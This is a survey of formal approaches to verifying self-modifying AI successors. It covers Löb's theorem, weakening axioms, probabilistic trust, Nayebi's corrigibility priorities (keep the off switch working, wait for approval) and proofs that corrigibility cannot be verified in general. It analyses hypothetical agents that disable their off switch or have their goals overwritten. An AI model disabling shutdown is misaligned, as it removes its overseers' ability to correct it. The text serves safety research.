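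One could require a proof that each new version of the program obeys a safety specification, which applies the idea of proof-carrying code to a system's own successors. If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, no unsafe version gets through, though the system will also reject some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita objects that recertifying each version carries no general guarantee of correctness. With a sound checker, however, the uncertainty is whether the system will find a proof. If it doesn't, the old version stays in place.

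As Franco and Gershenson point out, a certification method can cover only agents written in a way it can analyse, so it will fail to certify some trivially safe ones. This is less of a problem for a system that writes its own successor, because the system can choose code it can prove safe.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A harder problem arises when the successor will make its own decisions by proving things. Suppose an agent may take an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms:

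1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. But it also has to prove the second line in T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Löb's theorem states that, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can establish that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. If T could prove the second line for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

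The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add to T the axiom that S is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove S.
3. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, since adding "S is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves S.
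4. A system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the enlarged system contains a contradiction, and T therefore proves S.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. It affects an agent that upgrades itself as much as one that builds a separate machine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds no deep difference between creating a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. The hardest case is a successor more intelligent than its builder. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection" in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California.)

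The obstacle prevents only blanket trust in a successor's reasoning. An agent can still check each proof its successor produces, and it can prove some successors safe without relying on their reasoning, such as those that run on the interpreter without OPEN. Löb's theorem matters when safety depends on the successor making good decisions in situations its builder did not analyse.

### What the partial solutions give up

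One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms than its builder's. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent. Consistency is enough to trust a successor's proofs of safety properties in the formal sense, because a consistent system that can refute every false claim of safety cannot also prove one.

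An agent that reasons with ZFC can therefore trust the safety proofs of a successor that uses a fixed finite set of ZFC's axioms. That successor can trust another with a suitably weaker set, and so on. The designers can allow any number of generations but must choose the number in advance, and each generation can prove less than its predecessor.

Some schemes avoid this decline but allow an agent to postpone a task forever. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button. Each version can prove that the next one will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself, and no version ever does. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

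*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion of what a system may assert. It applies this notion to successors by letting the second agent think but not act. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding changes to some parts of its code. A fixed proof checker imposes a similar restriction. Either way, the machine cannot correct a mistake in the protected part.

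Another option is to change the logic of belief. Löb's theorem follows if an agent can form self-referential sentences, accepts the logical consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes whatever it can prove. Any logic that avoids the theorem has to weaken at least one of these conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the theorem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, and proposes two that avoid this problem.

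Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve certain properties when they modify themselves. But small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each of a thousand rewrites has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is about 63%.

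### Keeping the off switch working

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and if any agents it creates do too. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals, in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that nobody can reverse.
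5. Do the assigned task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a failure on one of the other goals. Nayebi proves that, in a mathematical game with a single decision, an agent pursuing these goals optimally always waits for approval. He extends the guarantee to many rounds by requiring every new agent to inherit the same goals, which avoids having to verify arbitrary successors.

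Real agents would have to learn the goals and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to these errors but also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, this factor is about 340,000 after 100 rounds. A useful guarantee over a long period would therefore require extremely small errors.

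Nayebi proves that when an attacker can overwrite an agent's goals, no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses the same reduction as for HaltHarm, with a violation of corrigibility in place of harm. Even a verifier with an oracle that correctly answers every instance of some undecidable problem would fail if the agents could use the same oracle.

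#### A limited number of steps

Nayebi then considers only violations within a fixed number of steps, H. He claims that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The algorithm in his proof simulates the agent many times and certifies it if the estimated violation rate is below 25%. But an agent that breaks the rule in 1% of runs would almost always pass, although it is unsafe by his definition.

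A more careful estimate would not repair the proof. An agent could toss a coin to set each variable in a 3-SAT puzzle, then disable the off switch only if the assignment solved it. The probability of a violation would be zero exactly when the puzzle had no solution. A fast test for whether that probability is zero would therefore give a fast randomised method for solving every problem in NP, and most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists.

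If the agent and environment make only finitely many random choices within H steps, a verifier can get an exact answer by trying every combination, though this may take exponential time. Simulation can be much faster, but it gives only a statistical bound. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation within H steps is below one in a thousand, provided that the simulated environment matches the real one. The check doesn't cover step H + 1, so the operator has to keep repeating it.

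### Systems that are safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an **AGI** if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

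Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is the task of deciding whether programs halt. In the simplest case, the AI system A always gives an answer and doesn't use randomness. They use the same kind of program that defeats a sound verifier. Their program G runs A on the question of whether G halts, then loops forever if A answers "yes" and stops otherwise. A "yes" would therefore be wrong, so a safe A never gives that answer, and G halts. People who trust A can take its safety as a premise and prove in a few lines that G halts. A can't give that correct answer, so by this definition it is not an AGI.

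The new element is trust, and the conclusion depends heavily on how the paper defines it. People may assume that A is safe, but A cannot act on the same assumption, because answering "yes" would make G loop forever. This has little to do with human ability, since a different AI system could make the assumption and solve G as easily as a person. That system would still fail on a program built the same way around its own answers. Under these definitions, a machine can also stop being an AGI when people start to trust it, even if the machine itself hasn't changed, because their trust gives them a proof they didn't have before.

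The definition of AGI is also very demanding. A system that solved every problem anybody cared about but answered "don't know" about G would not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that looser definitions might be compatible with one another. Their definition of safety covers only false claims, so a system could meet it and still take harmful actions, such as breaking into a bank.

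They also prove a version in which the stated probabilities may be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. A system that always finishes its analysis must then abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 99%. This version still requires the system to be roughly right about every program on which it does not abstain, so it does not cover a system that may be badly wrong about a few contrived programs.
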